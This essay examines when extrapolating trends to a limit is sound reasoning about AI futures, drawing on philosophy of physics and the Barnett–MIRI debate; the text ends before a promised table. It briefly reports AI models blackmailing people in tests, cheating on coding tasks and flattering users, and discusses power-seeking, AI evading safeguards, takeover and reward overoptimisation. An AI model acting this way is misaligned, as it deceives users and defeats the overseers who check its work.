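# When extrapolating a trend to its limit is valid reasoning about AI futures

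## What a limit argument is

A limit argument infers where a process ends by supposing that some trend or pressure continues. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such arguments because nobody has observed the states that interest them most. For example, an economy in which machines do all the work doesn't exist yet, so anyone with a view about it has to reason from the forces that operate now.

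Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, offer a clear specimen. They hold that someone will sooner or later build AI agents (systems that carry out whole tasks on their own) able to replace human workers entirely, because such agents are worth far more than tools that merely assist. Their illustration is cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer could turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Bans and regulations, in their view, can delay this outcome and cannot prevent it. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company that is hiring engineers to hasten the process, so its authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument has four steps:

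1. A trend or pressure exists. Agents that replace workers are worth more than tools that help them, which gives companies a reason to build such agents.
2. The trend or pressure continues. The same advantage holds for virtually every job that a human can do.
3. Nothing stops it. Governments can slow the technology down, but they cannot forgo it for good.
4. So the process ends in state S. Here S is the automation of virtually all human jobs.

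Hardly anyone disputes that the pressure exists. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, says the leading AI companies' stated goal is to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. People who welcome full automation and people who expect it to end in catastrophe therefore start from the same premise, but they disagree about later items on the list.

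Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, grows by 0.5 in the first year, and grows by half as much each year after that. Its values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. It rises forever and nothing stops it, but it never reaches 2. Similarly, the share of jobs that machines do could go up every year and level off at 80%. The argument needs a further premise, usually unstated, that the process goes all the way to S instead of levelling off first.

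### The basic terms

A *trend* is a persistent direction of change in something people measure. If a town's population goes from 10,000 to 10,200 to 10,400 in successive years, the trend is upward by 200 a year. A *pressure* is a cause that favors change in one direction, such as a financial incentive, and it can exist before any change has happened.

*Exponential growth* is growth by the same factor in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, while one that starts at 1 and adds 1 each year reaches 11. The *doubling time* is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If it grows by a factor g over a period t, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln g.

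One measured example is the time horizon of AI models, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa reported in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its paper on the measure in March 2025. The formula gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and worse for the newest models. If only the latest figure were off by a factor of two, the true growth would be between threefold and twelvefold, and the doubling time between 5.7 and 2.5 months.

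In mathematics, a quantity has a *limit* if it eventually comes within any chosen distance of some value and stays within that distance. The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … has the limit 1, and after ten terms it is about 0.999. Exponential growth has no finite limit, since it eventually passes any number. Running a trend "to its limit" can therefore mean either approaching a ceiling or growing past every bound. No physical quantity can grow past every bound in a finite world, and a claim of unbounded growth usually means that growth will continue long enough to bring about S.

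An *equilibrium* is a state in which opposing forces balance, so the system stays put. If the equilibrium is stable, the system also returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose a tap adds 10 litres of water a minute to a tank, and a drain removes a tenth of the tank's contents a minute. At 50 litres, the tank gains 10 litres a minute and loses 5, so the level rises. At 150 litres, it loses 15, so the level falls. It settles at 100 litres, even though the tap never closes. Someone who extrapolated from only the first few minutes would have predicted a flood. The drain is a countervailing force, meaning something that slows, stops or reverses a trend. It is the most important kind because it strengthens as the trend advances.

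Finally, an *endpoint* is the state that a process reaches or approaches. An endpoint claim is only about that state, not about when or how the process gets there. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 homes, none with fibre broadband. If a company connects 100 homes a year, it finishes in ten years. If it connects a tenth of the remaining homes each year, the endpoint is the same, but only about 650 homes are connected after ten years, and 99% coverage takes 44 years. The two plans differ in their rate of convergence, which is how fast a quantity approaches its limit.

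### Possibilities, slippery slopes and dated forecasts

People often mistake limit arguments for weaker or stronger claims. The weakest of these is that an outcome is possible, which requires only that nothing rules it out. An exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned this difference. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, defended the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. In the comments, Nina Panickssery objected to the reasoning that whatever can happen eventually will. She wrote that it proves too much, including contradictory conclusions.

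Raemon agreed that possibility is not enough and restated the argument with three premises: the thing can happen, there is a fairly strong reason to expect some process to steer towards it, and there is no reason to expect other processes to steer away from it. If these hold, then all else equal, it probably happens on a reasonable timescale. What counts as reasonable depends on how fast the steering process works, which could mean billions of years for stars and perhaps thousands for human engineers. This is the standard form with "probably" added. For example, if a search has a 5% chance of success each year, and the chance does not fall, then the chance of at least one success in 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

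Panickssery accepted that this makes superintelligence more likely. She then used the same form of argument to conclude that safe superintelligence is coming, which Raemon does not believe. Her premises were that the laws of physics permit a superintelligence that kills nobody, that people are trying to ensure that outcome, and that no one is trying to bring about the opposite.

Her parody is effective against any version of the argument that counts only what people intend, but less so against one that counts pressures nobody intends. Traffic jams, for example, form even though no driver sets out to cause them. Raemon believes that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it relentless, and that a relentless system will get around safeguards whatever its makers want. If that is right, a process does steer away from safety, and the parody fails on its third premise. If it is wrong, the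 original argument lacks the pressure it depends on. The dispute therefore depends on which pressures exist and which is stronger, and the form of the argument cannot settle that. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the belief that superintelligence is bound to come, makes the related point that the historical trends people extend to superintelligence also extend to other outcomes, such as the uploading of human minds, and that these outcomes exclude one another.

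A slippery-slope argument goes from a first step to a bad end through a chain of further steps, and usually concludes that nobody should take the first one. Each step needs its own support, and five independent steps that each have a probability of 0.8 have only a 0.33 probability of all happening. A limit argument relies on one pressure that acts throughout, so blocking one route matters less if the pressure can act through another. This makes it stronger than a slippery-slope argument when the pressure is real, but the two are hard to distinguish when the arguer has only asserted the pressure.

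A dated forecast makes a stronger claim than a limit argument because it specifies when something will happen. "Machines will do half of all office work by 2035" can be checked in 2035, but an endpoint claim without a date is not disproved by any number of years in which nothing happens. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is undated and also conditional: if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone dies. As *The title is reasonable* points out, the book does not confidently claim that such AI will come soon, so expecting slow progress does not contradict its thesis.

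The danger is inferring a dated claim from the undated one. According to *On Inevitability*, the word "inevitable" encourages this mistake because it covers the whole future, and almost anything happens over a long enough future. Someone may grant that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years, and then hear this used as a reason to build superintelligence today. The essay proposes specifying a time limit, calling an event n-inevitable if it is certain to happen within n years. People can then examine a claim such as "superintelligence is 10-inevitable," which the essay rejects.

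### Limit or equilibrium

Panickssery also objected to the word "limit". As she understood Yudkowsky and Soares, they expect an AI to kill people at the limit of something that nobody had properly defined. She agreed that treating an AI as an agent with preferences often predicts its behaviour well. One can then work out what a perfect agent with those preferences would do. But she argued that nothing guarantees the description still fits the AI at that extreme.

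Raemon replied that anything less than perfect would not be the limit, and that a suboptimal AI would notice and find a way to change, at least if its makers had pushed it hard to solve problems and it could improve its own thinking. The first claim is true by definition and so carries no information about real systems, but the second is a substantive prediction. Panickssery answered that this prediction conflated better thinking, more nearly optimal behaviour and the merging of conflicting drives into a single goal. Her distinction seems right, since people get better at thinking all their lives without their drives ever merging into a single goal.

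Elsewhere on LessWrong, Raemon has conceded that "in the limit" is confusing and underspecified, and that the phrase was his own gloss on Yudkowsky and may never have been Yudkowsky's wording. He suggested "equilibrium" instead. On this reading, the question is which stable states a system could settle into once all the forces in it have acted on one another, and stay in until some new shock disturbs it, rather than what value results from raising an input from 10 to 10,000. He named three such systems: a single AI mind that can modify itself, the human economy with its incentives to build AI and factions opposed to it, and the population of AI minds that might exist later. When he translated this back into the language of limits, the input that grows was a bundle of human labour, capital and time, and the function was the whole process by which people look at existing AI systems, ask how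 to get more profit, fame or power out of them, and try something.

The change of word helps because it brings in the opposing forces from the start. *The title is reasonable* argues that moderates must believe either that long-standing exponential trends suddenly stop or that they continue and the world becomes very strange. The change of word also weakens this dilemma, because a trend can instead slow gradually, as the rise of the water in the tank did when the drain caught up. Still, someone who expects AI progress to level off like this needs to explain what corresponds to the drain.

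One difficulty with equilibrium is that a system can have more than one. For example, repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on towards 0, while repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and so on without bound. The rule is the same, but the starting point determines the outcome. If AI development resembles this, knowing the forces that drive it is not enough to predict where it ends up.

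A limit argument is incomplete until its author names the variable that goes to the limit. At least five such variables are in common use, and each supports a different kind of claim.

| What goes to the limit | A claim of this form | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Given enough years of trying, someone builds superintelligence | How many years, and what the system is like |
| Compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model) | With enough compute and text, a model predicts text almost perfectly | Whether that much compute and text exists |
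| Intelligence | A sufficiently intelligent system can work out that more resources would help it | Whether it acts on that |
| Optimisation (the search for whatever scores best on some measure) | With enough training, a system does whatever scores best | Whether the score matches what its makers wanted |
| Competition | With enough rivals, only firms that cut every avoidable cost survive | Whether the rivals stay numerous and the rules stay the same |

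Evidence for a claim in one row is not evidence for a claim in another, so an argument that moves between rows needs a reason for each move. The limit also depends on what happens to other variables while the chosen one grows. Suppose, as a toy model, that an AI of capability x gets past safeguards of strength y in a share x/(x + y) of its attempts. If y stays at 10 and x rises to 1,000, the share is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as x keeps growing. If x stays at 10 and y grows, the share approaches 0. If x and y stay equal as they grow, the share remains one half. Whether the safeguards fail in the limit therefore depends on which variables grow and how fast they grow relative to each other.

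### Four questions and four arguments

Anyone who meets a limit argument can put four questions to it.

1. What goes to the limit? The essay by Barnett and colleagues speaks of the long run, which suggests time, but the work in the argument is done by the growing ability of the agents and by competition between the firms and nations that adopt them.
2. Does the limit describe real cases? Every actual system is finite. A result about a perfect agent, or about infinite compute, may be nearly true of systems that people can build, or it may hold only at infinity.
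3. What could stop the process? A countervailing force may be a law, a shortage, a physical barrier or a change in what people want, and the ones that grow along with the trend deserve the closest look.
4. How fast is it? Two processes with the same endpoint can be decades apart in arriving, as with the broadband plans, and a decision made this year may depend entirely on which of them is under way.

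Much of the debate about the future of AI relies on four limit arguments. The automation argument, which Barnett and colleagues make, concludes that machines will do virtually all the work that people now do. The self-improvement argument starts from the observation, central to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that AI can take over the research that produces better AI, and concludes that progress will feed on itself without bound. The power-seeking argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less obedience, so a capable enough agent will seek resources and stop obeying. The selection argument is that in the long run whatever is smart, fast and cheap outcompetes whatever is dumb, slow and expensive, so competition decides which agents remain. *On Inevitability* states this argument before disputing that superintelligence must come.

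## When a limit describes real, finite cases

Physicists face the question of whether a limit describes real cases whenever they treat a gas of some 10²³ molecules as if it had infinitely many. Philosophers of science have worked out when this is justified.

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2011) distinguishes two meanings of "in the limit." A *limit property* is the value that a property approaches along a series of cases. A *limit system* is an actual infinite or perfect case, with its own properties. For example, a doubling bacterial colony follows an exponential curve more closely as it grows, because rounding to whole bacteria matters less. But an infinite colony doesn't follow the curve at all, because doubling infinity still gives infinity.

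### Three shapes

Norton illustrates the distinction with three ways of enlarging a sphere of radius 1, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 3.

Cutting a sphere of radius 1 in half and joining the halves with a cylinder of length a gives a capsule with area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ratio of area to volume approaches 2. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it approximates a long capsule well.

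As a sphere of radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, approaches 0. There is no infinite sphere to serve as the limit system, because its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no two points are infinitely far apart. The limit of 0 still describes large spheres well.

Finally, stretching the sphere in one direction produces an ellipsoid of half-length a. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Yet the limit system is the same infinite cylinder as before, with a ratio of 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio of a long ellipsoid would give an answer about 15% too low, however long the ellipsoid was. The error remains because the ellipsoid always tapers towards its ends, even though its middle comes to look like a cylinder.

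| Shape | Ratio at a or r = 10 | Ratio at a or r = 100 | Limit of the ratios | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Growing sphere | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | No such shape |
| Ellipsoid | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 |

The ellipsoid example is relevant when someone reasons from a perfectly optimising agent, which is a limit system, to agents that people can build.

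In physics, the mismatch between finite and infinite systems can be drastic. Norton describes an endless chain of masses joined by springs. Any finite chain that starts at rest stays at rest and conserves energy. In the endless chain, the same equations allow motion to begin spontaneously, because the next mass along can always supply the push and there is no last mass. When the two conflict like this, physicists add conditions to the infinite system that rule out the strange behaviour.

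### Behaviour that appears before the limit

*Less is Different* (Butterfield 2011) argues that the weaker version of the limit behaviour, which finite systems already show, is what is physically real. Other philosophers have turned this into a test they call Butterfield's principle, which requires the limit behaviour to appear, at least approximately, before the limit. If it does, we can use the limit for the ordinary reasons that the infinite case is easier to calculate and its answer is close enough.

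One of his examples is a roulette wheel that the mathematician Henri Poincaré analysed. The wheel has equal arcs, alternately red and black, and is more likely to stop in some regions than in others. Poincaré proved that if this bias varies smoothly enough, the chance of red approaches one half as the number of arcs grows, because the wheel becomes nearly as likely to stop on one arc as on its neighbour.

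We can also calculate how close a real wheel comes to the limit. Suppose the likelihood of stopping at a point rises linearly from half the average to one and a half times the average over half a turn, then falls linearly back. With N arcs, the chance of red differs from one half by at most 1/(2N), which is 1.4 percentage points for 36 arcs. The limit therefore describes an ordinary wheel well, although no wheel has infinitely many arcs.

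The wheel model also breaks down when N is so large that each arc is narrower than an atom. Butterfield finds similar breakdowns in all his examples and says that discussions of limits almost always overlook them. The limit is useful when N is large enough for the approximation to be good but small enough for the model to hold.

### Batterman's objection

Batterman (2004) argues in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* that some limits are singular, meaning that behaviour at the limit differs in kind from behaviour approaching it. His main example is a phase transition, such as the loss of magnetisation when a magnet warms past a critical temperature. Thermodynamics represents this change as a kink or jump in a curve. But statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of particles, gives a smooth curve for any finite number of particles, and a kink or jump only for an infinite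 number.

Batterman argues that although a finite system's smooth curve gets very close to the kinked one, as its defenders say, this is the wrong kind of closeness, because a smooth curve stays smooth no matter how sharply it bends. If magnets really do change discontinuously, an account without a discontinuity leaves out something real.

Butterfield answers with a function that equals −1 when x is below −1/N, +1 when x is above 1/N, and rises in a straight line between them. The function is continuous for every finite N, but its limit jumps at 0. Judged only by whether the function is continuous, no finite N is closer to the limit than any other. But the function's value at x = 0.01 is 1 for every N from 100 upwards, as it is at the limit. The mystery comes from asking a yes-or-no question about something that changes by degrees. Norton adds that a true discontinuity in an ordinary piece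 of matter would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

Butterfield and Norton seem right about what anyone can measure, but their reply doesn't refute Batterman's second point, that a limit can show which details don't matter. Just before a drop of water breaks off, its neck has much the same shape whether the water is falling from a tap or flying off a wave. Equations that treat water as continuous, ignoring molecules, describe this shape until the neck is nearly as thin as an atom.

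Strevens's *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* defends a middle position with an example from genetics. Biologists often want to study natural selection without drift, the random variation in which genes get passed on. Their models have no parameter that removes drift directly, so they take the population size to infinity. For instance, if each offspring independently has a 60% chance of carrying some trait, the expected share is 60% in a population of any size. The standard deviation of that share is about 15 percentage points with 10 offspring and 1.5 with 1,000. It approaches zero as the population grows, so taking the limit removes drift but keeps the effect of selection.

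The yes-or-no trap is common in forecasts. For example, "machines do all the work" is false at any share below 100%, but "machines do at least 99% of the work" can come true well before the limit. Barnett and colleagues' prediction that virtually all jobs will be automated is therefore easier to defend than a prediction that every job will be.

### Fleas and the rate of convergence

Palacios (2018), in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!*, argues that Butterfield's principle is not enough, because the limit behaviour must also appear at realistic values, so the rate of convergence matters. Phase transitions pass this test because a real sample has around 10²³ particles and behaves almost exactly like an infinite one. Infinite-time limits can fail it. Physicists often explain a measurement as an average over infinite time, but some systems would take far longer than the age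 of the universe to get near that average.

Palacios uses a toy model invented by the physicists Tatiana and Paul Ehrenfest to explain the problem. Two dogs share 100 numbered fleas. Every second, someone draws a number at random, and the flea with that number jumps to the other dog.

Suppose that all 100 fleas start on one dog. When n fleas are on it, the next jump removes one with probability n/100 and adds one with probability 1 − n/100. The expected number after the jump is therefore 0.98n + 1. If n is 50, this is 50 again. Otherwise, the gap between n and 50 shrinks by 2%. After t jumps, the expected number on the first dog is

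50 + 50 × 0.98ᵗ

This gives about 80 fleas after 25 jumps, 57 after 100 and 50 after 10,000.

Palacios cites simulations by Emch and Liu, also with 100 fleas. In a run of 100 jumps, the numbers on the two dogs did not settle. In a run of 10,000, they fluctuated around equilibrium, in good agreement with the infinite-time prediction. A run can therefore be long compared with a single jump and still be too short for the limit to describe it. The formula shows why, at least when all the fleas start on one dog. The expected number on that dog averages about 71 over the first 100 jumps and 50.2 over the first 10,000.

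How long a system takes to get close to its limit also depends on its size. With 10,000 fleas, the endpoint is the same even split, but the gap shrinks by only 0.02% per jump, and after 100 jumps about 99% of the fleas are still on the first dog.

The fleas keep jumping even at equilibrium, and the number on each dog typically differs from 50 by about 5. All 100 fleas are certain to be back on the first dog eventually, but the average wait between such events is 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or about 4 × 10²² years, so this has no practical importance.

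### The order of limits

The flea model can also mislead if we know only that the number of fleas, N, and the number of jumps, t, are both very large, because that doesn't determine the share of fleas on the first dog. The expected share after t jumps is ½ + ½(1 − 2/N)ᵗ, which approaches one half if t grows without bound while N stays fixed, but approaches 1 if N grows without bound while t stays fixed.

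A simpler formula has the same feature. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right with probability x, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability xⁿ.

- Let x go to 1 first, and the agent completes a task of any length.
- Let n go to infinity first, and the agent fails, however close x is to 1.
- Let them move together, with x = 1 − 1/n, and the probability approaches about 0.37.

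So the same formula can imply both "in the limit, agents complete any task" and "in the limit, agents fail". Batterman points out that the order of the limits matters for magnets too. Taking the number of particles to infinity and then approaching the critical temperature produces a phase transition, while the reverse order does not. Economic models of automation can have the same problem if both the machines' share of tasks and the number of machines go to a limit.

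### Quantities that rise before they fall

In the examples so far, the expected value or ratio moves steadily towards its limit. Other quantities improve for a while and then get worse, so their early trend is a poor guide to where they end up. This often happens when people optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

AI developers use such a proxy when they train language models on human preferences. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judges and treated its score as the true one. They then trained smaller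 reward models on its choices to serve as proxies.

One way to optimise was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score is 0.75 at d = 1, 1 at d = 2, 0.75 at d = 3 and 0 at d = 4. Someone who stopped measuring at d = 1 would see only improvement. The peak, at d = 2, corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers.

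Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. The extrapolation worked because the formula already included the term that makes the score fall.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not have to make the true score fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of true score on average, however high the proxy score goes. A fall requires errors that get worse at the extremes. For example, a proxy may learn from examples in which longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. Gao and colleagues think such errors mainly explain the fall. They also infer that the loss becomes unbounded in the limit, a much bolder claim than their measurements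 support. They warn that the formula may fail for systems that can manipulate the proxy.

Later work supports the basic finding and adds a condition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar formula fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the result depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the greatest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

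√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K, which corresponds to d², is how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds log M, the data become the limit and further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew with M much as predicted. The growth is slow, since √log M increases by only about 40% over that 500-fold range.

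### A checklist

An inference from a limit to a real case is sound if it meets these conditions:

1. The property approaches a limit along a series of possible cases.
2. The claim is about that limit property, or someone has shown that the limit system shares it.
3. The limit behaviour appears, at least approximately, before the limit.
4. It appears at values that real cases reach within the period that matters.
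5. The model still holds at those values.
6. If several variables grow, the argument specifies their order or relative speed.
7. The quantity does not turn around on the way, or the argument allows for the turn.

Applying this list to social forecasts is an analogy. For the roulette wheel, the error is at most 1/(2N), and anyone can check whether that is small enough. Social processes seldom come with a known error bound. Nobody can say how closely wages in an economy that has automated 90% of its work would resemble wages in one that has automated all of it. People can also change the rules when they see where a process is heading, whereas the fleas follow the same rule forever. A forecaster can still use the list to find missing steps in an argument, but meeting its conditions in a model of society does not guarantee that society will behave like the model.

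## Whether endpoints are easier to predict than paths

We can't predict which of the Ehrenfests' 100 fleas will jump next, but we can predict that each dog will end up with about 50. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar claim about superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, because they would have to play at least as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They conclude that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever it is steering towards.

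An endpoint can be much easier to predict than the path to it. Suppose a spectator has an even chance of guessing each of Stockfish's moves. The chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion, but the spectator can be nearly certain who will win.

### What the chess example needs

Yudkowsky had worked out the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the former world champion Garry Kasparov instead of Stockfish. If Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky can only guess that each player will make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky, so he predicts the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because he assigns more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won, even though he can't specify which of them will occur.

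His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, but he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

The analogy depends on knowing the friend's goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). A passenger who knows that a driver always arrives can predict little if the driver could be going anywhere. To forecast what happens to people, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that nearly every outcome an AI might aim for would be fatal to us. The power-seeking argument, if it works, supplies that premise, but the chess example does not.

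### The dispute of 2024

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, would try to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize authors, objected that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new about the time before the catastrophe they expect. He had seen Yudkowsky answer that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out, because intermediate points are usually easier to predict.

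Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look, because errors accumulate. If someone takes a step left or right at random every second, a forecast of their position is typically off by one step after a second and by about ten steps after 100 seconds.

One commenter replied that people can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 without being able to predict the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single value. When we compare like with like, the climate of 2040 is easier to predict than the climate of 2100, and the weather in three days is easier to predict than the weather in ten days.

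Another reply offered the Gulf Stream as an exception. By the commenter's figures, it will collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the median date. A forecaster could then be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure that it will still be flowing in 2040. Even if those figures are wrong, the example shows how a later state can be easier to predict than an earlier one.

The same reply gave a simpler case, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. After one second, the atom is almost certainly still there. After one minute, the odds are even. After an hour, the chance that it has survived is about 1 in 10¹⁸. Uncertainty about whether it has decayed rises and then falls. An endpoint is easier to predict than the states before it when a change is bound to come, nothing reverses it, and nobody knows when it will happen.

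Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. Chemists, for example, can predict the final state of a reaction more easily than its unstable intermediate states, because theory and experiment both give strong reasons to expect an equilibrium. But he had seen no compelling argument that the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, would settle into a specific, easily predicted equilibrium that depends little on how people develop the technology. Even if it did, he added, someone would still have to show that everyone is dead in that equilibrium.

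This seems to me the right demand, and it applies to Barnett's own later work too.

The Mechanize essay on automation predicts an endpoint but not the route to it, so it also has to show that many routes lead to that endpoint.

### What makes an endpoint predictable

The examples in this debate are predictable for different reasons, and each reason requires the forecaster to know something different.

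| What makes the endpoint predictable | Example | What the forecaster must know | Closest claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known attractor, meaning a state that a system reaches from many starting points | Chemical equilibrium | Which forces act, and that nothing blocks them | Competition leads firms to automate |
| An average over many events | Climate | The causes that the events share | Machines do a given share of all tasks |
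| A repeated chance | Radioactive decay | The hazard rate, and how it changes | Someone builds superintelligence |
| A contest with fixed rules and a stronger player | Stockfish against a person | The rules, the players' goals and the gap in strength | A superintelligence defeats humanity |

A pinball machine has an attractor, the hole where the ball ends up. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that we can predict this outcome without being able to calculate the ball's path, and asked whether that makes gravity a genius. Others replied that the ball can get stuck on the way, because gravity never moves it uphill to bring it further down later. A good planner does make such detours. Economic pressure may resemble gravity more than a planner, in which case a law or a shortage could stall the process indefinitely.

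The path can also determine which attractor a system reaches. A December 2025 Lawfare review of the book lists three open questions on which the book's thesis depends, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. If safety methods, laws or rival AI systems from that period change the outcome, predicting the endpoint requires considering the path.

Averages are predictable when individual surprises cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 occupations has a 50% chance of being fully automated by some date. If the chances are independent, the automated share will probably be within about three percentage points of 50%. If a single law or technical breakthrough determines the outcome for all of them, the share will be either 0% or 100%. Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy gain something from averaging, but less than they would if occupations didn't depend on the same chips, models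 and governments. Averaging doesn't help predict whether an AI will take over, because a takeover is a single event.

The chess contest is the hardest case to apply to AI, because the rules of chess settle the questions Barnett raised about AGI. He asked why creating AGI would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, and why all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning means killing everyone or merely having more resources than people do.

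The rules of chess also give both players the same pieces. Stockfish could not win with only its king, however well it played, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate. A superintelligence would start with whatever resources people had given it or failed to protect, so a forecast needs to account for those resources as well as its intelligence.

Predictions about chess also rest on a long record of games. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 0.91 points per game, and one with an 800-point lead about 0.99. There is no such record of a superintelligence competing with humanity, so the size of the advantage that extra intelligence gives outside a board game remains a matter of argument.

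In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk praises a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares make two other "easy calls", that an ice cube in hot water will melt and that a lottery ticket will lose. The ice cube prediction works because the melted state is an attractor and because the behavior of a vast number of molecules averages out. The lottery prediction works by counting, since nearly all of the equally likely draws lose.

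Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most goals that would make an AI act friendly now would turn out badly once it pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that most conceivable reasons for a coworker to bring in cookies aren't generous, yet nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. Counting possibilities supports a forecast only if they are about equally likely, or if someone knows how to weight them. Training favours some goals over others, so a count of possible goals does not give the odds of a bad outcome.

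### Predictions along the way

A theory that can predict an endpoint should usually also make some predictions about intermediate times, though it need not predict every detail. Another participant in the 2024 thread noted that climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, but perhaps not what colour it is.

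Someone objected that Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, long before anyone could build an aircraft, because birds showed that flight was possible. Human brains similarly show that intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that they are the best that physics allows. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he denied that this supports a probability of doom above 80% this century, a view he attributed to several people at MIRI. Leonardo's reasoning gave no date for flight either, and his designs were no guide to the aircraft that people eventually built.

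MIRI's post argues that nobody can really demonstrate the most worrying capabilities, and that by the time someone can, it will be too late. If so, we should expect little warning. An uneventful present would then not be evidence for or against the theory, because both the theory and people who expect AI to go well predict it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, argued in the thread that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AGI will kill everyone" and "AGI will not kill everyone" make the same predictions up to some date, neither is more testable than the other before that date. This is a good answer to anyone who treats untestability as proof that doom won't happen, but it doesn't justify high confidence in doom, which must come from the theoretical argument alone.

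Barnett and colleagues ask for evidence from testable predictions about earlier systems, not from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite such systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively, and argue that these cases fit their theory that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues respond that humans do all these things, so the cases fit a theory of human-like drives better. To settle the matter, someone would have to name in advance a behaviour that one theory predicts and the other does not.

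### Whether what can happen eventually will

The claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence relies on a chance that repeats over time. A radioactive atom's chance of surviving keeps shrinking but never reaches zero (Ask a Mathematician, 2019). Atoms can decay at any moment (Physics FAQ), so dividing time into minutes or years is only a convenience.

The hazard rate of an atom is constant, but the hazard rate of a social event can change. Let hₜ be the chance that the event happens in year t, given that it has not happened before. The event fails to happen in the first T years only if it fails to happen in each of them, so the probability that it has happened by then is

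P(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

The table compares three hazards that all start at 1% a year. The first stays at 1%. The second equals 1/(99 + t) in year t, so it falls to half its starting value after about a century and keeps falling towards zero. The third stays at 1% for ten years and then halves every decade.

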